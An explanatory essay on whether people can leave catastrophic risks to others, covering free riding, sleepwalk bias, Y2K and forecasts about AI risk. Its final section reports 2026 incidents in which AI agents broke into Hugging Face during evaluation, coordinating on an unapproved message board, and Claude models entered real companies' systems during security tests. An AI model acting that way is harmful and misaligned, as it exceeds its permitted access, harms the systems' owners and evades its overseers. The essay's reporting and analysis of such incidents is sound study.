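# Leaving catastrophic risks to others: whether a person who does not act can still help avert them

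## What does the "others will do it" argument claim?

A catastrophic risk is a possible event that would kill or ruin a very large number of people, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. Philosophers call the risk existential if the event would end humanity or permanently destroy its prospects. Many people accept that such dangers are real but do nothing about them, often because they expect a government, scientists, or the minority who already worry to step in. Economists, psychologists and moral philosophers have each studied part of this expectation, mostly in separate literatures and mostly in relation to smaller problems.

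In a simple example, a hundred households live behind a levee, an earth bank that keeps a river out of their homes. The levee is crumbling and will hold through the next flood only if at least 60 households (the threshold) help repair it. Helping takes each household a few days of hard work. If the levee holds, all hundred houses stay dry, including those of households that didn't help. If it fails, all hundred flood. One householder thinks "the others will do it" and stays at home.

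### Four claims in one sentence

That thought can carry four different claims, and it is easy to slide from one to the next.

1. The forecast: other people will avert the disaster.
2. The effect claim: my help would add nothing.
3. The moral claim: I may therefore stay at home.
4. The credit claim: I still contribute in some way.

The forecast could mean that the levee will hold, or that it will hold even if the householder stays at home. Only the second prediction gives any support to the effect claim. Suppose a neighbour expects the levee to hold because she expects exactly 60 households to turn out, which is just enough, and she has counted this one among them. The householder can then prove her wrong by staying in bed. In an xkcd strip from March 2020, transcribed in Explain xkcd's *2278*, a man makes the same mistake of treating a question that is partly about himself as a question about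 other people. Two presenters show him a line climbing towards "bad" and warn him that it will get there unless someone acts. He asks whether anyone will. They answer that they don't know, which is why they are showing him the graph, and he tells them to let him know if things go wrong.

Even the stronger prediction doesn't establish the effect claim unless it is certain. If a householder is 90% sure that 60 others will come, there may still be some chance that exactly 59 will, in which case one more household decides the outcome. Extra help can also be useful when the threshold is safe, since the work goes faster and the bank may end up higher than the minimum. The effect claim doesn't depend on the forecast, so someone who expects the levee to fail can give the same reason for staying home as someone who expects it to hold. If only 30 others come, the levee fails with or without the householder,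 and "my help would add nothing" is as true as it would be with 90.

Now suppose the householder knows that 75 neighbours are already digging, so the flood will not get in. The number of diggers does not settle whether the householder may stay at home. That also depends on a moral premise, roughly that a person owes a share of the work only when the work would fail without it. Many philosophers reject that premise on grounds of fairness. Staying at home can also be permissible when the forecast is false, since a householder with a broken leg may stay in even if the levee is going to fail.

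The argument gives even less support to the credit claim. Two people might both stay off the levee while 75 neighbours work on it. One sleeps, while the other cooks for the diggers and minds their children, which lets two households help that would otherwise have stayed home. "Others will do it" is equally true for both, but only the cook contributes, indirectly, by enabling other people to reduce the risk. So any credit due to a person who does no digging has to come from something that person did, and the levee holding is not evidence that they contributed.

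### The argument at its strongest

The "others will do it" argument has no standard text. It appears in conversation and passing remarks, usually in a sentence or two, so its best version has to be pieced together. Roughly, the argument is that concerned people, meaning those who think a risk serious enough to justify bearing a cost to reduce it, need not be the whole solution. Large dangers threaten many parties who have their own reasons to act, and much protective work succeeds without everyone's help. If a levee needs only 60 of 100 households to build it, the other 40 can be indifferent, ill or busy and still be protected along with everyone else. On this view, concerned people are mistaken, and may exhaust themselves, if they assume that whatever their own circle leaves undone will stay undone.

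Skyler Crossman defends something close to this in *Does Somebody Have To, and Will Somebody Else*, a speech to the rationalist community, a loose network of people interested in reasoning well. Crossman questions a slogan popular there, "Somebody has to and no one else will," admiring the people who live by it but asking how they know it is true. In a recent trial, for example, volunteers let doctors infect them with dysentery, and Crossman thinks others would have come forward if those volunteers had declined. This example favours Crossman's argument, because a trial can usually wait while its organisers recruit a replacement, whereas a village with the river rising cannot wait for help. But Crossman treats whether somebody has to act as a separate question, and answers that people have a choice about which of the world's failings they take on. That answer would stand even if nobody else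 stepped up.

The strong version of the argument has a limit. Forty of the hundred households can stay home, but if one more does, the village floods. Each household can correctly observe that the levee doesn't need everyone, but it can't learn from this whether it is among the forty that aren't needed.

### Public goods and free riders

Economists would class the repaired levee as a public good, which is a benefit that everyone receives once it exists, whether or not they helped to produce it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* lists eight features that writers have used to define such goods, and most of them refine one of two ideas. The first is that nobody can supply the good to one person without making it available to the rest, and the second is that one person's enjoyment of it leaves no less for anyone else. Street lighting and national defence are standard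 examples. The levee fits both ideas, because the villagers cannot protect 60 houses and let the other 40 flood, and keeping one house dry leaves no less protection for the others. The protection is also compulsory, in the sense that a household can refuse it only by moving away.

Free riding is enjoying a benefit that others provide without helping to provide it. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives three conditions under which the temptation to free ride endangers the benefit itself: what each member gets depends mainly on how much the others contribute, a member will probably lose more by contributing than they gain from their own contribution, and one member's choice has little effect on how much the others give. A self-interested householder can then reason that if enough neighbours are working, the house will stay dry anyway, and if too few are, one more person digging won't help.

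In the levee case, this reasoning fails only when exactly 59 others turn out, because digging then saves the digger's own house. The case is therefore not a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the others do. But the Encyclopedia points out that a free-rider problem doesn't require refusal to be the better choice in every case. A householder who thinks it unlikely that exactly 59 others will turn out has the same incentive to stay home.

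The problem takes two forms. In one, 45 households turn out, the levee fails and everyone floods, so nobody gets a free ride. In the other, 70 turn out, the levee holds, and the remaining 30 stay dry without having helped. "The others will do it" is false in the first village and true in the second, even though the people who stayed home may have reasoned identically in both. The villages differ in how many people reasoned that way. The reasonableness of the person making the forecast therefore doesn't show whether it is true, because the forecast becomes false when enough households reason the same way.

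By 1740, David Hume had noticed that cooperation is harder in larger groups. Two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they share, he wrote, because each sees that the project will fail if he doesn't do his part, but a thousand people cannot, because each looks for an excuse to "lay the whole burden on others". Later experiments partly support him, finding that the wish to be well thought of helps small groups cooperate but weakens as the group grows. The Encyclopedia notes that some people also hold back solely because they dislike others living off their work, even when contributing would be worth it to them.

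Dutch farmers faced a real version of the levee problem. In West Friesland, according to *de dijkwerker*, a page by the regional water board HHNK, no central authority planned the ring dike. Farming communities built their own low dikes, and the water board assigned each farmer a stretch to maintain. Assigning stretches changes the incentives a good deal, because if one farmer neglects a stretch, everyone knows who is responsible, and the water comes through however well the neighbours have maintained theirs. Each farmer is therefore in roughly the same position as Hume's two neighbours. Preventing a pandemic seems hard to divide up this way.

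### Why protection from catastrophe falls short

In *Existential Risk*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2013) applied this theory to the largest dangers. Safety from existential catastrophe is a global public good, so any country that produces some of it, even a large one, captures only a small part of the value. Bostrom thinks the problem is worse than with most global public goods because the beneficiaries include everyone who might live later. Even a world government would capture only the benefits to people now alive. Future people would presumably pay a great deal for a little more caution today, but they have no way to do so.

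Bostrom also notes that risks differ in how many parties have to help. Any state with a space industry could build a defence against asteroids. Managing the climate may take an overwhelming majority of industrial and industrialising nations. Abandoning a dangerous line of research may take all of them, because one defector could undo what the rest achieve. In the levee example, the threshold would be about one household for the asteroid defence and a hundred for the research. "Others will do it" is therefore much more likely to be true of the asteroid defence, and anyone who says it about catastrophic risks in general is grouping together risks with very different thresholds.

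Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian government minister, took up the question in *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture that the Australian Treasury published. Call the effort that goes into reducing a risk *M*. Leigh's starting point is that

MSB(*M*) > MPB(*M*),

where MSB is the marginal social benefit, the value to everybody of a little more effort, and MPB is the marginal private benefit, the value to whoever makes that effort. A day's digging that strengthens the bank is good for a hundred houses, and the digger owns one of them. Free riding between countries is only one of five forces that Leigh holds responsible for the gap. Future people cannot vote or bargain. Firms keep the profits from dangerous capabilities, while much of the value of safeguards goes to their rivals. With so few precedents, official estimates of the risk may be too low. And politicians earn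 little credit for a disaster that never happens.

Leigh adds that a single voter has so little influence over a global danger that even learning about it is hardly worth the effort. This bears directly on the forecast that others will act. The householder who trusts the neighbours to mend the levee is also trusting them to have checked it, and each of them has the same reason to leave the checking to someone else.

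*The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) finds the same pattern among the companies developing the most advanced AI: robust precautions benefit many parties, but the costs fall on whichever company slows its development, limits what it releases or pays for emergency capacity that may sit idle.

Much of Bostrom's case depends on future generations, but Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue in a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism* (2025) that the shortfall remains even without them. They use the ordinary cost-benefit analysis that US agencies apply to road safety. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people, and they consider a package of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters that would cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years. If the package lowers the chance of such a catastrophe in that decade by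 a tenth of a percentage point, each American's risk of death falls by at least 0.055 points, since fewer than 9 billion people are alive. Across 330 million people, that comes to about 181,500 lives saved in expectation. At $7 million a life, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, the benefit is worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting at 7% a year for ten years reduces it to $646 billion, and counting only Americans already alive leaves about $517 billion, which is still more than the package would cost.

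The tenth of a point is a judgement, as are the estimates of risk behind it, and the conclusion is only as reliable as those judgements. Shulman and Thornley consider the figure conservative and think half a point is more likely. They say governments pass up such a bargain because of the same free-rider problem. A safer world would benefit a great many people, but few of them would gain personally from working for one.

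The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) reached a similar result for AI alone in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, using a different model. In most of the scenarios he considered, spending at least 1% of GDP a year would be worthwhile even if future generations were given no weight. Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, reports that Jones ran 10 million simulations and got an optimal figure of slightly more than 8% of GDP. In about a third of the simulations, the optimal amount was zero because the risk was negligible or the spending would have achieved nothing. So the case for a shortfall is strong on average but far from certain for any particular danger. Jones also describes how AI companies persuade themselves to race, using an argument almost identical to the effect claim: whatever is going to happen will happen even if we slow down.

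An effort can be undersupplied and still succeed. The village might do best to send 80 households, which leaves a margin, but send only 63. An economist would call that too few, yet the levee holds. The theory of public goods gives good reason to distrust easy forecasts that enough people will help, especially when the threshold is high and few people are paying attention. But it can't be used to predict how many will turn out, partly because real people are less selfish than the players in the model, and because they may behave differently once they can see the water rising.

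## Do people usually act in time when they see a disaster coming?

The theory of free riding gives reasons to expect that people will do too little about large dangers, but those who forecast disasters may wrongly expect people to do almost nothing. The philosopher Stefan Schubert (2016), in *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk*, coined the term sleepwalk bias for underestimating how much people will do to avoid a disaster they can see coming. His examples include Karl Marx's prediction that the ruling classes would fail to head off a bloody revolution, and forecasts that the world would run out of resources. Schubert thinks that in most or all of these cases, a catastrophe could have happened if people had not worked hard to prevent it.

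Schubert suggests two causes. First, extending a trend is easier than working out how people will react to it. If a river is rising ten centimetres a day and is a metre below the top of the levee, anyone can calculate that the flood will come in ten days. Predicting whether the villagers will raise the levee in time means guessing who will notice, who will organise the work and how many will come. Second, people confuse warnings with predictions. "The levee will fail unless we mend it" can be true even if the levee holds because the villagers mended it. But listeners, and often the speaker too, drop the condition and are left with "the levee will fail", which looks far too gloomy when the levee holds.

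He thinks the bias should make people somewhat less pessimistic, though other considerations may outweigh it. Researchers who study existential risk may have the same bias as everyone else, or may have thought about it enough to correct for it or even overcorrect.

A commenter on Schubert's essay quotes a much stronger claim by Scott Adams, the cartoonist who drew *Dilbert*. Adams's "law of slow-moving disasters" holds that whenever humanity sees such a disaster coming, "we find a way to avoid it". His examples are famine, nuclear war, the exhaustion of oil and the US government's debt. Other commenters objected that Thomas Malthus predicted food would run out if population grew without limit, which population hasn't done. They also objected that the peaceful end of the Soviet Union surprised nearly everyone, so it hardly counts as finding a way to avoid nuclear war, and that the US debt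 was still growing even though the deficit had shrunk. Food and oil remain Adams's best cases, but in both of them the people who found the solution could sell it, so they had much less reason to leave the work to others than someone who could mend a levee does.

One clear counterexample is enough to refute a law that begins with "whenever", but not Schubert's claim, which is only that sleepwalking is rarer than people expect. There are also well-known reasons to expect a good deal of sleepwalking. The *Ostrich Paradox issue brief* (2023), from the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, lists six biases that affect how people prepare for disasters, including planning over too short a period, forgetting past disasters quickly and copying what others do. Schubert could still be right, because people could prepare too little while observers expect them to prepare even less.

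### How a forecast changes what it predicts

Suppose an engineer announces the chance that a levee will fail. If she announces no risk, nobody works on it and the real chance is 80%. If she announces certain failure, everybody works and the real chance drops to 10%. Between those extremes, assume that each extra ten points of announced risk bring out enough workers to take seven points off the real risk. With *p* for the announced risk and *r* for the real risk once the villagers have responded,

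*r* = 0.8 − 0.7*p*.

If a forecaster announces an 80% risk that a village's levee will fail, the risk she measured before anyone acted, the real risk falls to 24%. The levee will probably hold, and she will look like an alarmist. If she announces 10%, few people act and the real risk is 73%. People's responses make both forecasts wrong, but the village is likely to flood only after the reassuring one.

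*Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating*, an essay on the blog Unfolding Atlas, calls this a paradox. A commenter replied that an accurate forecast usually still exists. In the example it is about 47%, because villagers who hear 47% do just enough work to leave a risk of 47%. Such a number always exists if the response changes smoothly with the forecast, but it may not if the response jumps. Suppose everyone turns out on hearing 50% or more, which leaves a risk of 10%, and nobody does on hearing less, which leaves a risk of 80%. Then no forecast can be accurate.

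However, the engineer's accurate forecast of 47% leaves the village about twice as likely to flood as a forecast of 80% would. People who want to prevent a disaster therefore have a motive to overstate the risk, and the Unfolding Atlas essay suggests this helps explain why climate scientists tend to sound gloomier in the popular media than in their papers. Overstatement presumably works less well each time, since villagers who have heard "80%" three times and stayed dry will discount the fourth warning. The essay recommends conditional forecasts instead, such as "80% if nobody works, 10% if everybody does". These stay accurate whatever the villagers do, and they show how much the work reduces the risk. Schubert cautions that a warning about what happens if nobody acts may not move people very much, because everyone knows that somebody will do something.

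A forecast that enough people will help can also make itself false. If a levee needs 60 households to work on it and 70 intend to, an announcement that enough are coming could lead eleven to stay at home, leaving too few. One of Schubert's commenters says that, similarly, private traders each felt free to be reckless before the 2008 financial crisis because they assumed that the monetary authorities had solved the problem of recessions.

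Predicting that few people will help doesn't reliably prompt more to come either. A householder who hears that only 20 neighbours are coming may give up, or may stay home because others are, since copying others is one of the habits on Wharton's list. A forecaster will therefore probably bring more people out by warning them about the river than by warning them that few neighbours are coming.

### The year-2000 problem

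People on both sides most often cite the year-2000 problem, or Y2K. Early computers had little storage, so programmers saved space by writing years with two digits. A computer that stored 1999 as "99" would store 2000 as "00" and might treat it as 1900. Anything that depended on the gap between two dates, such as interest payments, pensions and expiry dates, could go wrong in many systems at once.

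Some people saw the Year 2000 problem coming decades ahead. In Columbia Engineering's *Y2K oral history*, a programmer recalls raising it with a boss 22 years before the date. The boss replied, "Relax, somebody will fix it by then." Programmers also expected the problem to solve itself as owners replaced their machines, according to the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem* (1999). In *The Millennium Bug*, Anderson (1999) describes a bank where he worked in 1986. The bank was installing accounting software with two-digit years, and its computer security manager warned that the software would begin to fail in 1999. The manager's superiors told him that the board had approved the plan and would tolerate no opposition. The manager resigned, and the bank later spent a fortune on repairs.

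Small failures helped to raise the alarm about Y2K. *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017) repeats a story that the retailer Marks & Spencer rejected a delivery of tinned meat because its computer read an expiry date in 2000 as one in 1900. In 1992, a 104-year-old American woman was invited to join a class of four-year-olds. Even so, a 1995 survey of 535 British organisations found that 70% of IT managers were fully aware of the problem but only 15% of senior managers were, and that 8% of the organisations had carried out a full audit. Congress held its first hearing in April 1996. The Congressional Research Service's *Year 2000 Problem* puts estimates of the worldwide repair cost at that time as high as $600 billion. By March 1998, the economist Edward Yardeni was telling readers of *Year 2000 Recession?* (1998) to "Prepare for the worst." Ten months before the deadline, the Senate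 committee found that national emergency planning was only beginning and that many company boards still saw Y2K as a matter for technicians.

The organisations that owned the computers did most of the work, under pressure from auditors. By 1997, says Thomas, who led the Y2K business at the consultancy Deloitte, most audit firms had told clients that auditors could not approve their accounts without proof that their essential systems would keep working. Programmers came out of retirement to repair code that they or their colleagues had written decades earlier. Deloitte hired an aircraft hangar to handle the work for General Motors in Europe. Governments also coordinated. In December 1998 the United Nations brought together delegates from about 120 countries. John Koskinen, who ran the US effort, later testified that probably half of them weren't sure why they were there. Six months later more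 than 170 countries sent delegates, and nearly all had a serious national programme.

Nextgov's *World spent $200 billion on Y2K fixes, U.S. says* (2000) reports that on 1 January 2000 Koskinen put the worldwide cost at $200 billion, half of it in the United States. Thomas gives $300 billion to $500 billion but admits that the evidence for this figure is poor. Very little went wrong that night. Slot machines stopped at a Delaware racetrack, and a video shop in New York State billed a customer $91,250 for a film listed as a hundred years overdue. In a much more serious failure in Britain, a hospital computer miscalculated women's ages, and more than 150 pregnant women received wrong results from tests for Down's syndrome.

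### Was the work needed?

The economist John Quiggin (2005), in *The Y2K scare*, argues that organisations wasted most of the money they spent on the Y2K bug. Italy started late and did little, many small firms did nothing, and neither suffered much. He thinks that, except in a few critical systems, owners should have waited for faults to appear and then fixed them, as they do with other bugs. There was also evidence for this before the deadline. The consultancy Gartner had estimated that 35% of failures would occur during 1999, but there were no reports of critical systems failing that year. Anderson, a computer scientist, had been worried enough in 1996 to buy a secluded house with a well. Three weeks before the deadline, he reported that Cambridge University had repaired or replaced some of its systems, but that none of the bugs it had found would have seriously harmed its operations if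 left until January.

Defenders of the Y2K effort can point to faults that engineers caught in time. Thomas reports that when a Swedish nuclear utility set a reactor's computers forward to 1 January 2000 as a test, the computers shut the reactor down. The US Coast Guard found errors that would have disabled ships' steering. The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000) says that Italy's large companies certainly did not ignore the problem, whatever its government did in public. Thomas quotes figures that support this. In 1999 Italy spent about $97 per telephone line, compared with $195 in the United States. The number of lines is a rough measure of how computerised a country was.

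The late starters also paid less for the same work. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which the UN and World Bank backed, reported that repairs cost $1 to $2 per line of code in 1996 and that people expected the price to pass $4. Instead, the price fell to a few pennies because the early starters had paid for automated tools. They had also found out which kinds of equipment were safe, so others didn't have to test them again. Quiggin answers that if waiting was so cheap, Australia should have waited too. That is good advice for one country, but not every country could have followed it, because somebody had to pay for the tools. Italy could wait because the countries that depended most on computers felt they had to start early.

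Stephen Horn, the congressman who led the House of Representatives' inquiries into Y2K, offered a weaker defence. According to Computerworld's *U.S. Congress Backs Federal Efforts on Y2K* (2000), he argued that the money must have been well spent because private companies had spent heavily too, and their boards would not have allowed waste. But Quiggin explains why boards might have allowed it. A manager who recommended waiting would get little credit if all went well and a lot of blame if it didn't, while one who recommended checking everything was safe either way, because people could credit the repairs if nothing went wrong.

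Most likely, the large financial systems, which were full of dates, needed repair, but much of the fear about chips buried in lifts, pumps and power stations was misplaced. The Senate committee's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) defends the spending as necessary, but also records that experts had expected 2–3% of such chips to fail and that testing in late 1999 put the figure at 0.001%. Y2K supports Schubert only where repairs prevented real damage, because there the gloomy forecasters had underestimated how much people would do, which is sleepwalk bias. Where there was little to repair, they had instead overestimated the danger.

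It was also easier to organise a response to Y2K than to most dangers. Y2K had a fixed date, and an organisation that ignored it would suffer many of the consequences itself, like the Dutch farmers who each had a stretch of dike to maintain. Phillimore and Davison (2002), in *A precautionary tale*, point out that the companies and governments that championed early action on Y2K routinely opposed it on global warming.

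### When people sleepwalk

After readers raised counterexamples, Schubert added five conditions that make people more likely to sleepwalk into a disaster. He thinks forecasters don't distinguish enough between dangers that meet these conditions and dangers that don't, so they expect a moderate amount of sleepwalking everywhere when there is a lot in some cases and little in others.

The disaster may come too fast. The Titanic took more than two and a half hours to sink, but it had lifeboat places for only about half the people aboard. Its owners could have added lifeboats at any point before it sailed, but not after it hit the iceberg. Whether a disaster is too fast depends on how long the remedy takes, and a danger that moves slowly for years can speed up at the end and leave too little time. Conversable Economist's *The Hemingway Law of Motion* (2015) discusses this pattern under the phrase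 "gradually, then suddenly", but warns that people can also use it as an excuse to act before there is any evidence. Adams's law covers only slow-moving disasters, and people can't always tell beforehand which ones will stay slow.

People may be unable to see a danger, or unsure that it is real. Schubert gives the 2008 financial crisis as an example, and artificial general intelligence (AI with the full range of human abilities) as a possible second. Before 2008, banks had packaged risky mortgages and sold them on so many times that regulators, and often the banks themselves, couldn't tell who would bear the losses. Governments were willing to act, and put together huge rescues within weeks once large banks began to fail, but by then they could only limit the damage.

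People can see a danger and still put more pressing concerns first. According to Penn Today's *Why don't we better prepare for disasters?*, experts had warned for years of a catastrophic flood in Houston before Hurricane Harvey arrived in 2017, and in the previous decade the city had already had several floods of a size that officials expect once in 500 years. Forgetfulness and short planning horizons, two of the biases on Wharton's list, would explain why a city might not act on such clear warnings.

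Conflict can stop people from acting on a danger they all see. After the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand on 28 June 1914, Europe's governments had a month before the first declaration of war. They knew what their armies could do, and no technical obstacle prevented peace. But a government that held back its army to ease tensions would be worse prepared if war came anyway, so each had a reason to mobilise. Schubert also counts free riding as a form of conflict, with climate change as his example. July 1914 alone refutes Adams's law, but whether it counts against Schubert depends on what people predicted at the time. If most observers expected the diplomats to prevent war, they made the reverse of the error he describes.

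Finally, the problem may turn out to be harder than it looked, as it did for many companies during Y2K. The Senate committee listed firms whose repair estimates had risen, including AT&T, from $300 million to $900 million, and McDonald's, from $8 million to $30 million. They coped because they had the money and had found out in time. A company that found this out in December 1999 would have had to go back to working on paper.

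### Why the record gives no success rate

A list of examples can't show how often people act in time, because a writer can choose which cases to include. Suppose that in the past few centuries people foresaw 1,000 disasters and averted 900. A writer could fill a book with ten of the successes or ten of the failures. Every case would be true, but readers of either book couldn't learn from it that the success rate was 90%.

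Adams listed cases that turned out well. The European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons* comes from a collection of case studies from 1896 to 2000 in which regulators responded late to early warnings. The agency was right to pick such cases because it wanted to learn from mistakes, but nobody can use the collection to work out how often regulators are late. One of Schubert's commenters proposed instead taking a representative sample of past predictions and warnings and checking how each turned out.

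A sample of foreseen disasters would probably miss many successes, because a disaster that people avert quietly leaves little trace. It would also count some false alarms as successes, because nothing happens whether people removed a danger or the danger never existed. Y2K had official inquiries on several continents, and the International Y2K Cooperation Center still concluded that the full extent of the threat "will never be known".

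Extinction poses a further problem that careful sampling cannot solve, because a failed response leaves nobody to record it. Imagine 1,000 civilisations that each face five threats to their existence. If each has a 99% chance of surviving any one threat, about 951 survive all five. If the chance is 50%, about 31 do. In both cases, historians in every surviving civilisation would find five threats and five successes in their archives. Humanity would therefore have a perfect record so far whether it had been careful or lucky.

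Survivors can still learn from near misses and smaller catastrophes, which include failures. But these are an imperfect guide, because people facing smaller dangers often get some practice. The engineers who fixed the Year 2000 computer bug had years of early errors to learn from, such as tins of food wrongly rejected and school invitations sent to the wrong people. A danger that could kill everyone might give no such warning, and if it did kill everyone, nobody would be left to learn from the mistake.

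## Has this expectation held for risks from advanced AI?

On 6 August 2019, AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, interviewed Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student working on AI safety at Berkeley. They discussed the danger that a very capable AI system might pursue goals its makers never intended, deceive them, and end up killing everyone. Shah guessed there was roughly a 90% chance that this would not happen, even if longtermists (people who give priority to the far future) did no further work on it. In the levee example, this is like saying the bank will probably hold even if one group of worried households stays home.

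### Why Shah was optimistic

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, Shah's main reason for optimism is that AI will probably improve gradually. If so, systems will fail in small ways before they can fail catastrophically, and researchers will see the small failures and correct their causes. He thought that almost any route to extinction would involve an AI deceiving people, and he would be very surprised if nobody had caught a weaker system doing so first. He cited fairness as a precedent. Someone noticed that AI systems were treating people unfairly, and a great deal of research followed, although companies kept using the systems in the meantime.

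Shah also thought developers would be careful for selfish reasons, because extinction would kill them too. He considered racing a bad trade for a company, which would gain a little power but slightly raise the chance of its own destruction. He gave less weight to two other reasons. Stronger systems might be easier to understand, because they would come to use the same concepts as people, such as objects and causes. He also doubted the classic picture of a machine that uses general intelligence to pursue a single goal, since the systems of the time looked more like bundles of rules of thumb. He said this doubt mostly made him less confident in the arguments for danger, and wasn't much of an argument for safety.

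His optimism depended heavily on gradual progress, by which he meant without sudden jumps, even if it was fast in calendar time. If AI went from below human level to far above it within a week, he put the chance of doom at about 70%, though he had very little confidence in that number.

It also depended on researchers repairing the underlying fault rather than just hiding the symptom. Shah knew that others expected them to hide it, and said he wasn't sure why their intuitions differed from his. When he summarised the interview in Rohin Shah's Alignment Newsletter, a reader replied that people in machine learning tend to try random fixes until something looks as if it works. The fairness example is good evidence that researchers notice problems and study them a lot, but it doesn't settle whether they repair the underlying faults.

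### What the 90% referred to

Asya Bergal of AI Impacts asked Shah how likely things were to go well by default, and he answered "80 to 90%, 90%, maybe." Summaries of his answer soon changed both whose help was assumed to be missing and what counted as a good outcome. *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism* (Bergal 2019) was one of these summaries.

| Wording | Who does no extra work | What has a 90% chance |
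|---|---|---|
| The question in the interview | "us doing safety research or something like that" | Things go well |
| AI Impacts, summary above the transcript | Current longtermists | AI does not cause extinction by acting against humans |
| Bergal, October 2019 | Nobody in particular | AI systems are safe |
| Shah's newsletter | Longtermists | AI does not cause an existential catastrophe |

Humanity could survive and still lose control of its future, for example by gradually handing the economy over to AI systems, which Shah mentioned as a possibility. At his request, AI Impacts added a note that he had been considering only AI systems that pursue goals other than our own. He later said that the wording about extinction was the best of the options, and that on another day he might have answered 80% or 95%.

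Shah was counting on ordinary AI researchers to do a great deal. Bergal's wording, "safe without additional intervention", is the easiest to misread because it could mean that nobody needs to do anything.

### Why a 10% risk can still justify more work

The main reply to Shah is that a 10% chance of extinction is still an enormous risk, which Shah never denied. With 8 billion people alive, that means 800 million expected deaths, not counting anyone who might live later.

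Whether more work is worthwhile depends on how far it would lower the risk, so a forecast of probable safety also doesn't settle that question. A research programme that cuts the risk from 10% to 9% saves 80 million lives in expectation, and so does one that cuts it from 90% to 89%. An optimist and a pessimist could therefore agree on the value of the same programme. But if nothing anyone does can change the risk, further work is useless, however high the risk is.

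AI Impacts interviewed three other researchers who were fairly optimistic, and they drew different conclusions about what to do. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI from human feedback, thought that AI lowered the expected value of the future by about 10%. According to Shah's newsletter, Christiano also thought that a concerted effort by longtermists could halve that loss, because so few people were working on it. Robin Hanson, an economist, wanted perhaps a hundred people to monitor the problem and everyone else to save their effort until it was clearer what needed doing. Hanson and Christiano disagreed about how much early work could achieve, which can't be inferred from the probability of disaster alone.

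Shah kept working on the problem and now leads work on artificial general intelligence safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. He and other concerned people did the extra work that he had left out of his forecast. If advanced AI turns out to be safe, that won't show that it would have been safe without their work.

### Barnett and the inattentive public

In 2023 the researcher Matthew Barnett similarly argued that many stories about AI disaster assumed the rest of society would barely react. In one, a medical AI hacks into a large computer cluster and the public forgets about it within days. Barnett thought this was implausible and quoted an objection from Schubert, whose idea of sleepwalk bias fits the story well.

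As evidence, Barnett pointed to President Biden's executive order on AI, a summit in Britain, a hearing in Congress, a statement by leading scientists that mentioned extinction, and an open letter calling for a pause. These all happened while AI was still doing little harm. He expected governments to regulate more strictly as systems became more capable, and estimated a 60–90% chance that by 2035 the United States would require sensible tests for deception in the most powerful models.

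He wanted people already worried about AI to ask which problems would be solved without them and to work on the others, rather than relax. One candidate was that the values of AI systems might drift over the long term. Another was badly designed regulation, such as a 1998 American copyright law that made it illegal to bypass a digital lock even when doing so infringed nobody's copyright.

Barnett's question is still relevant, but his evidence now looks weaker. A hearing, a summit and two open letters show that people had noticed a danger, but they don't reduce it. The executive order came closest to reducing the danger, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. It is also unclear how much of the reaction came from people who weren't already concerned. Barnett credited it mainly to impressive new language models, but the Center for AI Safety organised the scientists' statement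 and the Future of Life Institute organised the letter about a pause. Both organisations exist to reduce such risks. A politician who read the statement in 2023 may have counted as "society responding", but people who were already concerned had written it and collected the signatures.

### Noticing and fixing in 2026

Shah and Barnett expected people to notice problems and then fix them. By the end of 2026, there was much more evidence that people had noticed problems than that they had fixed them.

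In July, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was evaluating them. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes an attack that lasted several days and that the agents coordinated on an unapproved message board. OpenAI let investigators from METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, work on site for six days. The incident fits the first half of Shah's forecast quite well, because a serious failure came before any catastrophic one and people studied it.

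There is much less evidence of a repair. Cotra (2026) reports in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that OpenAI and Anthropic, another leading developer, both said they had slowed some training to improve safety. Slowing down may give engineers time to find a fix, but it doesn't fix the problem itself. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR thought outsiders should find out after such incidents, including whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned countermeasures would deal with the cause. Until someone answers those questions, nobody can tell a repair from the kind of patch that Shah's critics expected.

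Anthropic had its own incidents, in which Claude models entered real companies' systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a faulty configuration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff found three cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. They found a fourth, from January, only in August, when they were gathering transcripts to share with METR and came across a set that the scan had left out. They then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Anthropic did notice the problem, but it found one case about seven months late, and perhaps only because it was preparing records for an outsider.

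So far, the legal response also amounts to noticing the problem rather than fixing it. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, the Los Angeles Times reported, alleging that the July attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. A lawsuit can give every developer a reason to be more careful, but this one had barely begun. Anthropic showed interest in regulation by drafting a bill, which leaked, but a draft fixes nothing. The bill would also have overridden so much state law that Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, did not think it clearly better than no bill at all.

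Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophe from misalignment, meaning from pursuing goals their developers didn't intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, thought this was probably right, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. Their conclusion is reassuring, but it doesn't show that people noticed or fixed a danger. The three reviewers, who work for METR, could rely only on Anthropic's internal report, and they were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

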